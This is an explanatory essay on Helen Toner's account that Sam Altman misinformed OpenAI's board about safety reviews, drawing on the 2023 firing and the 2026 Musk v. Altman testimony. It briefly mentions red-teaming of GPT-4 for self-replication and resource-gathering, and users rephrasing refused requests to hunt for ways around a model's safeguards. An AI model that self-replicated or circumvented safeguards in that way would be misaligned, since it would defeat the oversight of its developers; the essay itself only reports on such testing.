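# Helen Toner's account of what OpenAI's board was told about safety

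## OpenAI's board, its safety reviews and the 2023 firing

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, was a director of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In November 2023, she and three other directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees and investors revolted, Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board that month. In May 2024, she said publicly that one reason for the firing was that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. The board's new chair responded by citing a law firm's review of the firing. Assessing her claim requires some knowledge of OpenAI's unusual corporate structure and the few safety procedures it had at the time.

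### How a nonprofit came to control a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2017 its founders were convinced that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). They announced one in March 2019. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and any returns above it belonged to the nonprofit.

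The nonprofit's board controlled this company. The company's first legal duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles for building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) safely and for everyone's benefit. Investors and employees all signed agreements accepting that this duty came before their financial stake. Critics of OpenAI's later restructuring, writing as Not For Private Gain, have quoted the company's operating agreement, under which the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

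In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can replace them. OpenAI's investors did not have that power. Microsoft put $1 billion into the new company at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, but it got no seat on the nonprofit board, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. On paper, the directors could hold back a profitable product or dismiss a successful chief executive, and the largest investor had no vote to stop them.

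At a trial in 2026, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit's board oversees the people who manage the organisation rather than managing it itself. He said one of the board's most important jobs is to choose the chief executive, judge their work and replace them if they are not advancing the mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that the lawyers on one side were paying him $1,500 an hour, and that OpenAI's lawyer attacked him for knowing nothing about AI technology. Neither fact seems to weaken his testimony much, because his description of a board's job is an ordinary one.

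The events Toner described all took place before OpenAI changed its structure. Under a reorganisation announced on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group and holds 26% of its equity, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

### The directors and what they could know

At the end of 2022 the board had nine members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the board's chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were Toner; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined in November 2018; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; the venture capitalists Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd resigned during 2023, and their seats were still empty in November.

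These departures mattered more than they may have seemed to at the time, because they reduced the number of votes needed to remove a director. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the board remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. That takes five votes on a board of nine but only four on a board of six. By the autumn of 2023, the board had six members, three insiders and three outsiders. The outsiders, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, needed one insider to vote with them, and Sutskever became the fourth vote.

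OpenAI had tried to stop directors' financial interests from influencing their decisions. Under the 2019 rules, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at any one time, and only those without a stake could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. OpenAI (2023) noted in its announcement of the firing that the independent directors held no equity, so Toner had no shares in the company when she voted to remove its chief executive.

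The 2019 announcement contains rules on voting and payouts but doesn't mention any staff, inspector or safety officer answering to the board. The outside directors had jobs elsewhere. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, led research, product and safety, and she worked under Altman. A director who wanted to know whether a new model had passed its safety review would normally ask Altman or somebody whose career depended on him. Directors could talk to employees directly, but they first had to suspect that there was something to ask about.

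McCauley made much the same point under oath in 2026, when she said that the structure needed the organisation's leadership to keep the board informed. She had voted to fire Altman, so she had a strong reason to stress this. But the point also follows from how OpenAI had set up the board, whose part-time members could dismiss the chief executive but relied mostly on him for the information they needed to make that decision.

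### Safety review before the firing

The best public description of OpenAI's procedures in this period comes from October 2023, a few weeks before the firing, when the British government asked AI companies to set out their safety policies ahead of its AI Safety Summit. OpenAI (2023) and Microsoft both described a Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies ran together. This was an internal review panel, separate from the board of directors on which Toner sat.

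Microsoft dated the panel's processes to 2021. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one had to go through review before its first release or a later deployment. Staff at both companies then documented for the panel how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, and included the results of adversarial testing and any outside evaluations. Either company needed the panel's approval to deploy the model. Microsoft then ran a second review of its own, on how the model would behave in a particular product.

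The panel ruled only on deployment and, as OpenAI acknowledged, had no say in whether to train a larger or more capable model. OpenAI also wrote that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first deployment to qualify for review. If so, OpenAI did not need the panel's approval to launch ChatGPT on an older model in November 2022. Microsoft wrote that the companies had by then used the process on "several frontier models", including GPT-4, but did not name the others. The two statements are compatible if the other models came after GPT-4.

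Both descriptions leave out details that would later matter. Neither company stated where the thresholds lay, who sat on the panel, what happened if the two sides disagreed, or whether anyone had to tell OpenAI's directors about the outcome. An outsider therefore could not tell from published documents whether a given release needed the panel's approval, and a director would have had to ask.

OpenAI did other safety work before releasing GPT-4. It brought in outside red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its faults, to test for four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, risks from the model's use of tools, and self-replication. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, got early access to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found early versions ineffective at it. OpenAI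 also published a "system card", a report on the model's risks and what the company had done about them. Of the procedures OpenAI listed, only the Deployment Safety Board's review had to end in approval before a release.

OpenAI had not yet published a rule tying the level of danger to what the company would do about it. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* explained that in October 2023 the company was still setting up a team to write one, then called a Risk-Informed Development Policy. The resulting Preparedness Framework was the company's first published safety framework. OpenAI (2023) dated the beta version 18 December 2023, a month and a day after the firing. Staff were to score each model as low, medium, high or critical in several categories of risk, both before and after safeguards. OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored medium or below, and would stop developing one whose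 risk it could not bring below critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

The framework also gave the directors a written role in these decisions. Altman would make them day to day, and the board would be told and could overrule him if it thought the risks too high. SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) described this power as a veto. Toner and McCauley had left the board by then, so when Toner later spoke of OpenAI's "formal safety processes" in her time as a director, she must have meant the earlier, sparser arrangements.

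### The firing and the reinstatement

The events of November 2023 ran as follows.

- **17 November.** Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and D'Angelo removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. They also took the chairmanship from Brockman, who resigned from the company the same day. Murati became interim chief executive.
- **18 November.** Investors pressed for Altman's return, and the directors began to discuss it.
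- **19 November.** Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive in Murati's place.
- **20 November.** Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new research group of their own. Some 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever was one of the signatories, and he apologised publicly for his part in the firing.
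- **21 to 22 November.** The two sides settled, and Altman returned as chief executive.

Under the settlement, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chair, along with the economist Larry Summers. Altman also made concessions. He and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and he agreed to an investigation into his conduct, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out. He rejoined the board in March 2024, after the investigation ended.

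When the directors announced Altman's firing on 17 November, they wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered them in doing their job. They gave no example and did not mention safety as a reason. For six months, the public knew little about their reasons beyond that phrase and a good deal of anonymous reporting.

### Musk v. Altman

Most of the sworn evidence about these events comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought in 2024 over a different dispute. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, gave it $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, claiming that they had breached a charitable trust, by using money given for a charitable purpose for something else, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping them. Musk wanted up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's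 nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and the for-profit company dismantled. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had no conditions, that he had himself supported a for-profit arm, and that he was trying to damage a competitor of xAI, the AI company he had started in 2023.

The case went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman could not be trusted, and the quarrel with the board that served before the settlement was useful to them. So the jury heard from Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati, as well as Altman, Brockman and Taylor. McCauley appeared by video deposition, which is sworn testimony recorded before a trial and played in court. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors to treat depositions exactly like live testimony, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's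 Altman over Elon Musk*.

She also reminded them that a lawyer's questions and statements are not facts. The same caution applies to the press coverage, where some of the harshest phrases about Altman come from Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, describing what a witness had said. When Molo told Altman that McCauley had accused him of creating a "toxic culture of lying", Altman answered that he was not aware of it "in those words".

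On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision was the judge's, and she adopted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims. The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). They did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust or, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported, whether Microsoft had helped them do it. Musk said he would appeal.

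The verdict therefore did not settle whether Altman misled his board. That allegation was not one of Musk's claims, and it came up only as evidence about Altman's character and how OpenAI was run. Even if the jurors had reached the merits, they could have found for either side without saying whether they believed Toner. No court has ruled on the sworn testimony supporting her account.

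## What Toner said, and when

Toner said almost nothing about safety when she first explained the firing. She was more specific in May 2024, in an article and an interview published two days apart, and still more specific in sworn testimony that jurors watched in May 2026. Her wording changed each time, and much of the later argument with OpenAI is about that wording.

### The first explanations

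After leaving the board, Toner posted on X that the decision "was about the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". She added that the directors had not been trying to slow down OpenAI's work, although some people had assumed they were. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, quoted Vinod Khosla, an early investor, who blamed the firing on the directors' attachment to effective altruism, a movement that tends to favour caution in building advanced AI.

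The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Toner on 7 December 2023. She told the paper that the directors had wanted to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission, but she would not discuss the incidents behind their decision. In Robison's summary of the interview, Toner said the firing was about a lack of trust, not AI safety. She also said a lawyer for OpenAI had warned her that she would breach her duties as a director if she did not resign immediately. She called this an intimidation tactic.

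The remark about safety is compatible with what Toner said six months later, when one of her main examples was inaccurate information about safety procedures. Directors can trust a product and still distrust what the chief executive tells them about how the company reviewed it. In 2023 she seems to have been denying that the board fired Altman over a dangerous product or a technical breakthrough, and her later claim was about the information the board received. But her December 2023 remarks gave readers no hint that safety procedures were involved, and a critic could say that she added safety to the story afterwards.

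WilmerHale's investigation was still going on at that point, and Toner had been advised to keep quiet until it ended.

### The Economist article

On 26 May 2024, about two months after the investigation ended, Toner and McCauley published a guest article in The Economist. They wrote that Altman's long-standing patterns of behaviour had, among other things, "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI board member gives her reasons for Sam Altman's short-lived dismissal* (2024). They presented this as their belief and did not say in that passage what Altman had done to safety oversight. They also reported that senior executives had complained to the board of "a toxic culture of lying" and of behaviour that amounted to psychological abuse. People have often credited the executives' words to the two former directors.

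They mainly argued that governments must regulate AI companies because self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Business Insider reported that they stood by their decision to remove Altman. They also complained that OpenAI had not released the WilmerHale report.

Toner made a similar case in a TED talk that year, calling for independent "AI auditors" so that companies would not be "grading their own homework", according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*. OpenAI's failings supported that argument, so she had a policy reason to describe them, besides any personal grievance. This doesn't make her account false, but the article gives too little detail for anyone to check it against events.

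### The TED AI Show interview

Toner gave the more detailed account in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, released on 28 May 2024. She wrote that day that she had recorded it a few weeks earlier, so the interview probably took place before the Economist article appeared. She spent about eight minutes on OpenAI, and most of the rest of the episode was about AI policy.

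Toner told the host, Bilawal Sidhu, that the board existed to make sure OpenAI's public mission came before profits. She said Altman had for years made that job very difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company, and "in some cases outright lying to the board".

Withholding information, misrepresenting something and lying are three different accusations. A chief executive can withhold information by keeping quiet. He misrepresents something if he gives a false picture of it, even through carelessness or because he is misinformed. He lies only if he says something he knows to be false, so proving a lie requires evidence of what he knew at the time.

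Toner then said she could not share every example, but she gave four. She did not say which charge each one supported, so that can only be inferred from her wording.

Toner complained that information about ChatGPT was withheld from the directors, who had no advance notice of its release in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter.

**The OpenAI Startup Fund** is the company's venture capital fund. Toner said that Altman did not tell the board he owned it, while constantly claiming to be an independent director with no financial interest in the company. His silence about the fund would count as withholding, and his claim to independence would count as misrepresentation if owning the fund made it untrue. The board had reason to want to know, because a financial stake would have barred him from some votes. But someone can own a fund on paper without profiting from it, and Toner did not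 say that Altman made money from this one.

Toner said that on multiple occasions Altman "gave us inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" that OpenAI had. Her claim is best described as an allegation of misrepresentation.

In the autumn of 2023, Toner co-wrote a paper for policymakers that seemed to criticise OpenAI and favour Anthropic, a competitor. Altman objected to it, and Toner said he then "started lying to other board members" to get her off the board. This is the only one of her four examples in which she used the word "lying".

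Toner said that Altman himself had given the board inaccurate information about safety more than once, but she did not say that he knew it was inaccurate. She had used the word "lying" less than a minute earlier and used it again shortly afterwards about the paper, so she may have chosen the milder word deliberately. But she was speaking in a conversation, and her list of examples came straight after a general charge of lying, so a listener could reasonably have counted the safety example among the lies. The narrower reading still seems safer, because she said only that the information was inaccurate.

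Toner's claim covers only formal procedures, and OpenAI also did safety work of other kinds. By saying "small number", she also criticized the company, implying that it had few formal procedures. If so, a director who was wrong about one of them was wrong about a large part of the system. Later reporting and testimony connected her claim to the Deployment Safety Board, but she did not name that panel in the interview.

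Some press coverage was less specific. Hetzner reported the general charge of lying, the ChatGPT launch and the dispute over the paper, but left out the safety procedures. In an update on 30 May, The Decoder wrote that Toner had accused Altman of lying on several occasions, including about "safety precautions in AI development". That accusation is broader than the one she made and harder to prove.

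### The paper and the two executives

Toner thought the press had "way overplayed" the research paper. She said its content had nothing to do with the firing. It mattered because of what Altman allegedly told other directors afterwards. By then, in late October 2023, they were already talking seriously about dismissing him. If her dates are right, the quarrel can't have started those discussions, although it may have hardened her own view. According to OODA Loop, Bloomberg had earlier reported that Altman tried to remove her over the paper.

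Toner gave much more weight to conversations with two executives, mostly in October. They told the board that they could not trust Altman, that he had created a toxic atmosphere, and that he was the wrong person to lead the company to artificial general intelligence. They saw no point in giving him feedback because they did not believe he would change. They also sent screenshots and other documents about times when they said he had lied or manipulated people. Toner said that both executives had since tried to play down what they told the board.

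She didn't name them, but they were probably Sutskever and Murati. Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 describing a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and set executives against each other.

Toner also said that the startup incubator Y Combinator had fired Altman from an earlier job, and that managers at his first company, Loopt, had twice asked its board to fire him. She based both claims on press reports and used the word "apparently" about Loopt, so they aren't evidence of what she learned as a director.

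### From unreliable information to failed oversight

Toner drew a conclusion from the inaccurate information that was more serious than the inaccuracies themselves. Her reasoning went roughly as follows.

1. The directors had a duty to oversee the company independently.
2. Altman was their main source of information about it.
3. Several times, what he told them about its safety procedures was inaccurate.
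4. They therefore could not know how well those procedures were working or what needed to change.
5. Without that knowledge, they could not oversee the procedures.

This argument would hold even if Altman never lied, because directors who rely on an honest but badly informed chief executive know just as little. It also doesn't show that OpenAI's safety procedures failed, since they could have worked well without the directors being able to know. Toner did not say in the interview that OpenAI had released a dangerous product.

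The fourth step is the weakest. Toner said that it was "basically impossible" for the board to know how well the procedures worked. But the directors must have learned the truth from somebody, or they would not have known that Altman's information was inaccurate. They could question staff, and two executives did eventually come to them. It seems more accurate to say that the directors could not rely on their normal source and learned of mistakes only when they happened to hear from someone else, which is still a serious problem for a part-time board.

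She applied similar reasoning to the firing as a whole. She said that Altman could offer an innocent-sounding explanation for any single incident, but that after years of such incidents, all four directors who fired him had concluded that they could not believe what he told them. This argument is hard for outsiders to test because it depends on how many incidents there were and how good the explanations were, and Toner had shared only some of the incidents. She had also been on the board for only about two years before the vote, having joined in late 2021, whereas McCauley had been there since 2018.

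### What she held back

In 2024 Toner gave no document, date or model for the safety claim and did not say how many times she meant by "multiple occasions", so outsiders had almost nothing to look up. Her ChatGPT example included a month and a product, which other people could check.

She explained her reticence in a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*. As a former director, she still had confidentiality obligations to OpenAI, which she said did not apply to former employees in the same way. Lawyers in continuing legal proceedings could also compare her statements and make trouble over small discrepancies, and some people had spoken to her in confidence. She called the TED AI Show interview the most detailed account she had been able to give. She said there was no deep secret left to reveal, only a lot more "almost boring detail".

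In November 2023, for example, Reuters reported that employees had warned the board about a breakthrough called Q*, and many people took this to be the real reason for the firing. In the same interview, Toner called the story "totally false". She had not corrected it earlier because the directors did know about the underlying research, which was still confidential. So her silence on a point is not good evidence that she had nothing to say about it. But it doesn't support her account either, and in 2024 readers had to take the safety claim on trust.

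### The sworn accounts

Toner gave a deposition in 2025, and the court unsealed parts of it before the trial, according to *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026). Under oath, she gave some details missing from the interview, including episodes involving GPT-4 and its successor, GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyers began playing video of the deposition to the jury on 6 May 2026.

Toner kept to her earlier account of the firing in general. She said it started when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. The directors had spoken among themselves of "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause". Ortutay and O'Brien quoted her as saying that the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to board oversight.

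Toner's wording on safety changed again in her testimony. She said Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*. In 2024 she had complained of inaccurate statements about procedures. Her testimony made a wider claim, about risks, that covered omissions as well as errors, but she again stopped short of accusing him of lying about safety.

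Toner said she was not surprised to learn of ChatGPT from Twitter, because "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things" (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She concluded that Altman did not want to help the directors oversee the company, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She was better placed to know what the directors had not heard than why, since a chief executive may also leave things out because he is busy or thinks them minor.

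Toner gave OpenAI some credit for its safety reviews, though she had no need to. She said that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that there was no clear-cut way to test whether one was safe, but that the Deployment Safety Board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" while she was a director. When she gave the deposition, she still worried about the panel's "fragility", Piedmont Exedra reported. Her comment on the methods also suggests that she had been able to see something of how the panel worked, which is another reason to think that "basically impossible" was too strong.

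The jury watched McCauley's deposition the next day. She testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", The Mendocino Voice reported. She sorted the board's worries into "buckets": resistance to oversight, lies, and the concerns of senior leaders. She said that Altman's behaviour had led to "repeated crisis events" and that the board was hearing that other people at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty. Atkins (2026) used the best-known phrase from the Economist article in her headline, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*. McCauley's testimony is not new evidence of a toxic culture, because she was again passing on what the board had heard from others.

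McCauley had more direct knowledge of the dispute over Toner's paper. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports her testimony that Altman lied to another director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner removed. McCauley knew from her own intentions, not from Toner, whether that claim was false, although she relied on the other director for what Altman had said. Toner's explicit accusation that Altman lied about the paper therefore has better support than her general remarks in the interview suggest.

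Altman took the stand on 12 May and denied being dishonest. He considered himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", Ortutay and O'Brien reported.

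## The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022

The ChatGPT launch is the easiest of Toner's examples to check, because she named a product and a month and other people could contradict her. It is relevant to how well informed the directors were and how reliable Toner is as a witness. But it is not an example of inaccurate information about safety procedures, and OpenAI probably had no formal review to pass before the launch.

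Toner said in 2024 that nobody told the board about ChatGPT in advance and that the directors learned of it on Twitter. In her deposition she added that she had seen screenshots there, according to Robertson and colleagues. If these showed people's conversations with the chatbot, it was already in use by the time she heard of it. SCMP's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman* described the directors as seeing an announcement on Twitter, but the words it quoted from Toner don't mention one.

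The claim about "the board" only makes sense for the six outside directors at the time, because the other three, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked at OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT.

### How the launch looked at the time

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and staff referred to it as a "low-key research preview". The Atlantic later reported that many employees who had not worked on it, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had launched. One employee told the magazine that some who did know had bet on how many people would try it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's public description was also modest, and the chatbot became a hit only over the following days and weeks, as SCMP noted.

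ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a model that software developers had already been able to use since March 2022 through OpenAI's API. The API lets a programmer's software send text to a model and get text back.

According to the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #10*, Altman told Bloomberg in January 2025 that he had expected ChatGPT to do well from the start, and that he had "forced" people to release it when they thought it wasn't ready. If that is right, the launch was quiet but not routine, because the chief executive had overruled his staff. But Altman was speaking two years later, after ChatGPT had become an enormous success, and people tend to remember having expected their successes.

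### Whether the outside directors knew

Three of the six outsiders have given sworn evidence on this, and all three said that the board was not told.

Toner's account is the best known, though press reports differ slightly on her remark about being used to an uninformed board. Robertson and colleagues quoted her as saying "not being very informed about things", while Local News Matters (2026) left out "very", which makes the remark harsher. Local News Matters also connected the remark to the release of GPT-4 in 2023. The Daily Journal and the other reports connected it to ChatGPT, so the Local News Matters reporter may have confused the two releases.

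According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, McCauley testified that Altman did not inform the board of the decision to launch ChatGPT publicly. More broadly, she said the directors lacked confidence that the information they received "allowed us to make decisions in an informed way".

Shivon Zilis is in one respect the most useful of the three witnesses, because she had left the board before the firing and had no vote to defend. She told the jury on 6 May 2026 that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the launch happening "without any semblance of board communication". It was the first concern about Altman that she had raised internally. Lopatto, Peters and Field (2026) report that she also said the matter came up at a board meeting.

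Zilis's complaint that the board had heard nothing makes much more sense if she made it after the release. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), a wire report in Khaleej Times, could give a different impression because it presented her testimony as a hint of turmoil while OpenAI was preparing the release, as if the directors had objected beforehand. That would contradict Toner, since directors who objected in advance must have known about the release.

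Zilis's close ties to Musk are good reasons to treat her account carefully. She works at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, and has four children with him. Fortune (2026) reported that she told the court they live together when he is in Austin. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, she was a co-plaintiff in his lawsuit but dropped out before the trial. His lawyers represented her when she testified. OpenAI alleged that she knew of Musk's plans for a competing company while she was still on OpenAI's board. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers tried to show she had kept Musk informed about the company's decisions after he left the board. Zilis testified that she did not discuss her work at OpenAI with him once she was a director.

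OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, also challenged her memory. Robertson and colleagues observed that her answers in court often differed slightly from those in her deposition, and the jury saw video of the earlier answers. She now recalled some messages she had previously said she did not recall. When she explained that she had since gone through the documents many times, Eddy replied, "Your long-lost memories have since been recovered."

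These problems don't seem to affect what Zilis said about the launch. Local News Matters's list of the main points in Eddy's cross-examination covers Musk's plans for Tesla, his knowledge of the for-profit company, the founders' promises, and Zilis's own vote for the 2023 Microsoft deal, but not the launch. Its absence is only weak evidence that OpenAI accepted her account, because the launch was a side issue in the case and the judge had warned the lawyers that they had little time left. Zilis was not uniformly hostile to Altman either. She considered him a friend and sent him a kind message after he was fired. When she criticised a proposed energy deal with Helion, a company in which he had invested, she acknowledged that he had disclosed his interest and had not voted.

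Her phrase "entire board" is harder to take literally, since Altman was a member and presumably did not voice extreme concern about himself. It is also unclear how many of the other outside directors she could speak for. D'Angelo, Hoffman and Hurd do not seem to have said publicly whether they knew in advance.

Altman has come closest to a denial. In the Bloomberg interview, he brought up the accusation that he hadn't told the board about the launch and said he had "a different memory and interpretation of that", but conceded that he had certainly not presented ChatGPT as something that would be "a huge deal". He did not say whom he had told, when, or how he had put it. Perhaps he mentioned a chatbot project in passing and the directors did not realize he was announcing a product, in which case both sides could be sincere. But this is a guess, and his answer is too vague to be strong evidence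 against the first-hand accounts of three people who say they had not heard about the launch.

He had a chance to be more precise under oath. Lopatto and Field (2026) covered his testimony almost minute by minute, and their entries do not mention the launch among his answers about the board. They quoted him as saying only that he felt badly for "the misunderstandings" with the directors. They were writing a live blog, not a transcript, so the launch may have come up without their noting it.

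The new board did not deny Toner's claim either. Taylor and Summers replied to her in The Economist in May 2024, arguing that the launch had been a small matter, but they did not say Altman had told the directors about it.

The outside directors, as a group, therefore very likely had no notice of the launch. The evidence could be stronger, because all three witnesses were recalling the event years later and had either fallen out with Altman or were close to someone who had. The minutes of the meeting Zilis described would be better evidence if they recorded the complaint, because they would have been written before there was a firing to justify.

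### Whether Altman should have told them

In the best case made for the company, Taylor and Summers wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project to learn how useful its models were in conversation, and that GPT-3.5 had already been available for more than eight months.

Much of this is persuasive. A board oversees managers and does not approve every release, and nobody can blame Altman for failing to warn the directors of a success that his staff did not foresee. Márquez, in *‘We Learned About ChatGPT on Twitter’*, called ChatGPT one of the most important technology products of recent years. People can easily assume that it already seemed that important in November 2022, and Zilis may have done so when she called the launch "that whole massive thing".

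The argument about the old model is weaker than it looks because the risks of a release depend on more than what the model can do. They also depend on who can use it, how they use it and how many of them there are, and OpenAI changed all three when it released GPT-3.5 through a free chat page.

- **Users.** To use the API, someone had to open a developer's account and usually write some code. Anyone who could type could use ChatGPT, including children and people with no idea that a language model can state falsehoods fluently.
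- **Manner of use.** A program that answers in conversation invites people to confide in it and ask its advice. Someone who gets a refusal can also rephrase the request and try again, which makes it easy to hunt for ways around a model's safeguards.
- **Scale.** A fault that affects one conversation in a hundred thousand may never appear among a few developers. With millions of users, it will appear every day.

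Microsoft's second review covered how an approved model would behave in a particular product, and it would have been pointless if approval of the model were enough. The phrase "built on" GPT-3.5 also allows for changes that OpenAI made to turn the model into a chatbot. Taylor and Summers did not discuss those changes.

A release can also affect what other companies do. The Wall Street Journal reported that Toner's October 2023 paper praised Anthropic, which had not released its own AI tool until after ChatGPT appeared. Even if one disagrees with her about the value of waiting, the nonprofit board existed to ask questions about OpenAI's mission, including whether a launch might push competitors to hurry.

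A further problem with the "research project" defence is that if OpenAI launched ChatGPT to find out how people would use its models in conversation, it was experimenting on the public. In a January 2025 essay that Zvi quoted, Altman wrote that the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. On that view, the decision to first release a model to the public is part of the company's safety policy, and directors responsible for overseeing that policy would want to hear about it.

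Altman should probably have told the directors about the launch, but a two-line email would have been enough, without asking for their approval. It would have let them ask what OpenAI had done to prepare. Given what people at OpenAI expected on 30 November, not sending one was a modest lapse. Its seriousness depends partly on what else he was telling the directors at the time. Leaving out this launch was odd if they normally heard about small releases, but much less so if they met a few times a year to discuss budgets and strategy.

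Within days of its launch, ChatGPT was clearly more than a minor experiment. Low expectations were no longer an excuse for not briefing the directors, and Altman had every reason to tell them how the company was handling it. It isn't clear when he first did so.

### Whether the silence was deceptive

Toner has not accused Altman of lying about the launch, and the evidence would not support that accusation. A person deceives others by staying silent if he does so to leave them with a false belief. Showing that here would require some sign that Altman thought about telling the directors and decided not to, or that he gave a misleading answer to a question about upcoming products. None of the three witnesses is reported to have described anything like that.

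The Atlantic's account suggests that Altman may not have been hiding the launch from the directors in particular, since people in safety roles may not have known about it either. He gave Bloomberg a similar explanation for the board's broader complaints, denying that he had been "sneaky" and saying that because OpenAI was moving so fast "the board did not understand the full picture". He thereby concedes a good deal to Toner, because her argument that oversight failed does not depend on whether he left the directors uninformed through haste or deliberately.

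The best evidence for a less innocent explanation is Sam Altman's own claim that he overruled staff who thought ChatGPT wasn't ready. A chief executive in that position might not want to give his directors a chance to side with the staff. But "not ready" could have meant that the chatbot gave poor answers rather than that it was unsafe, and there is no evidence that Altman was worried about what the board would do.

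Futurism also quoted Altman as suggesting, in the same interview, that people ask any current board member whether he had ever done anything sneaky. Most of those directors joined after the firing and could not have known what he told their predecessors in 2022, though D'Angelo, who served on both boards, could have.

According to Robertson and colleagues, Toner concluded that Altman had little interest in helping the directors do their job. This is a milder charge than deception, and it fits the launch reasonably well, since a chief executive who cared about keeping his directors informed would probably have thought to tell them. But forgetfulness would fit too. Toner was inferring a habit, so her conclusion needs support from other occasions, preferably ones where OpenAI had to complete a formal review and Altman told the directors something definite about it.

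## The GPT-4 approvals and the test in India

In the winter that ChatGPT launched, Altman told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board, the review panel OpenAI ran with Microsoft, had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had approved only one. This is the incident that best fits her complaint about safety procedures. Also in 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the panel's approval. Altman did not mention this to the directors during a long board meeting.

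The two stories involve different faults, though people often tell them together. The approvals story is about a false statement, which anyone with the panel's records could check. In the India story, Microsoft skipped the review and Altman didn't tell the board. How much his silence matters depends on what he knew at the time.

### Three enhancements to GPT-4

Toner gave none of these details in her 2024 interview. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, told the story in a 2025 book about OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, dates Altman's statement to "winter 2022" and describes the enhancements as "somewhat controversial". GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so "winter 2022" probably means the last weeks of 2022 or soon after, rather than January 2022.

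The story closely matches the wording of Toner's complaint that Altman gave inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. In this case, Altman himself told the directors something inaccurate about the one procedure that required approval before a release. But this is a single occasion, and Toner said there were several.

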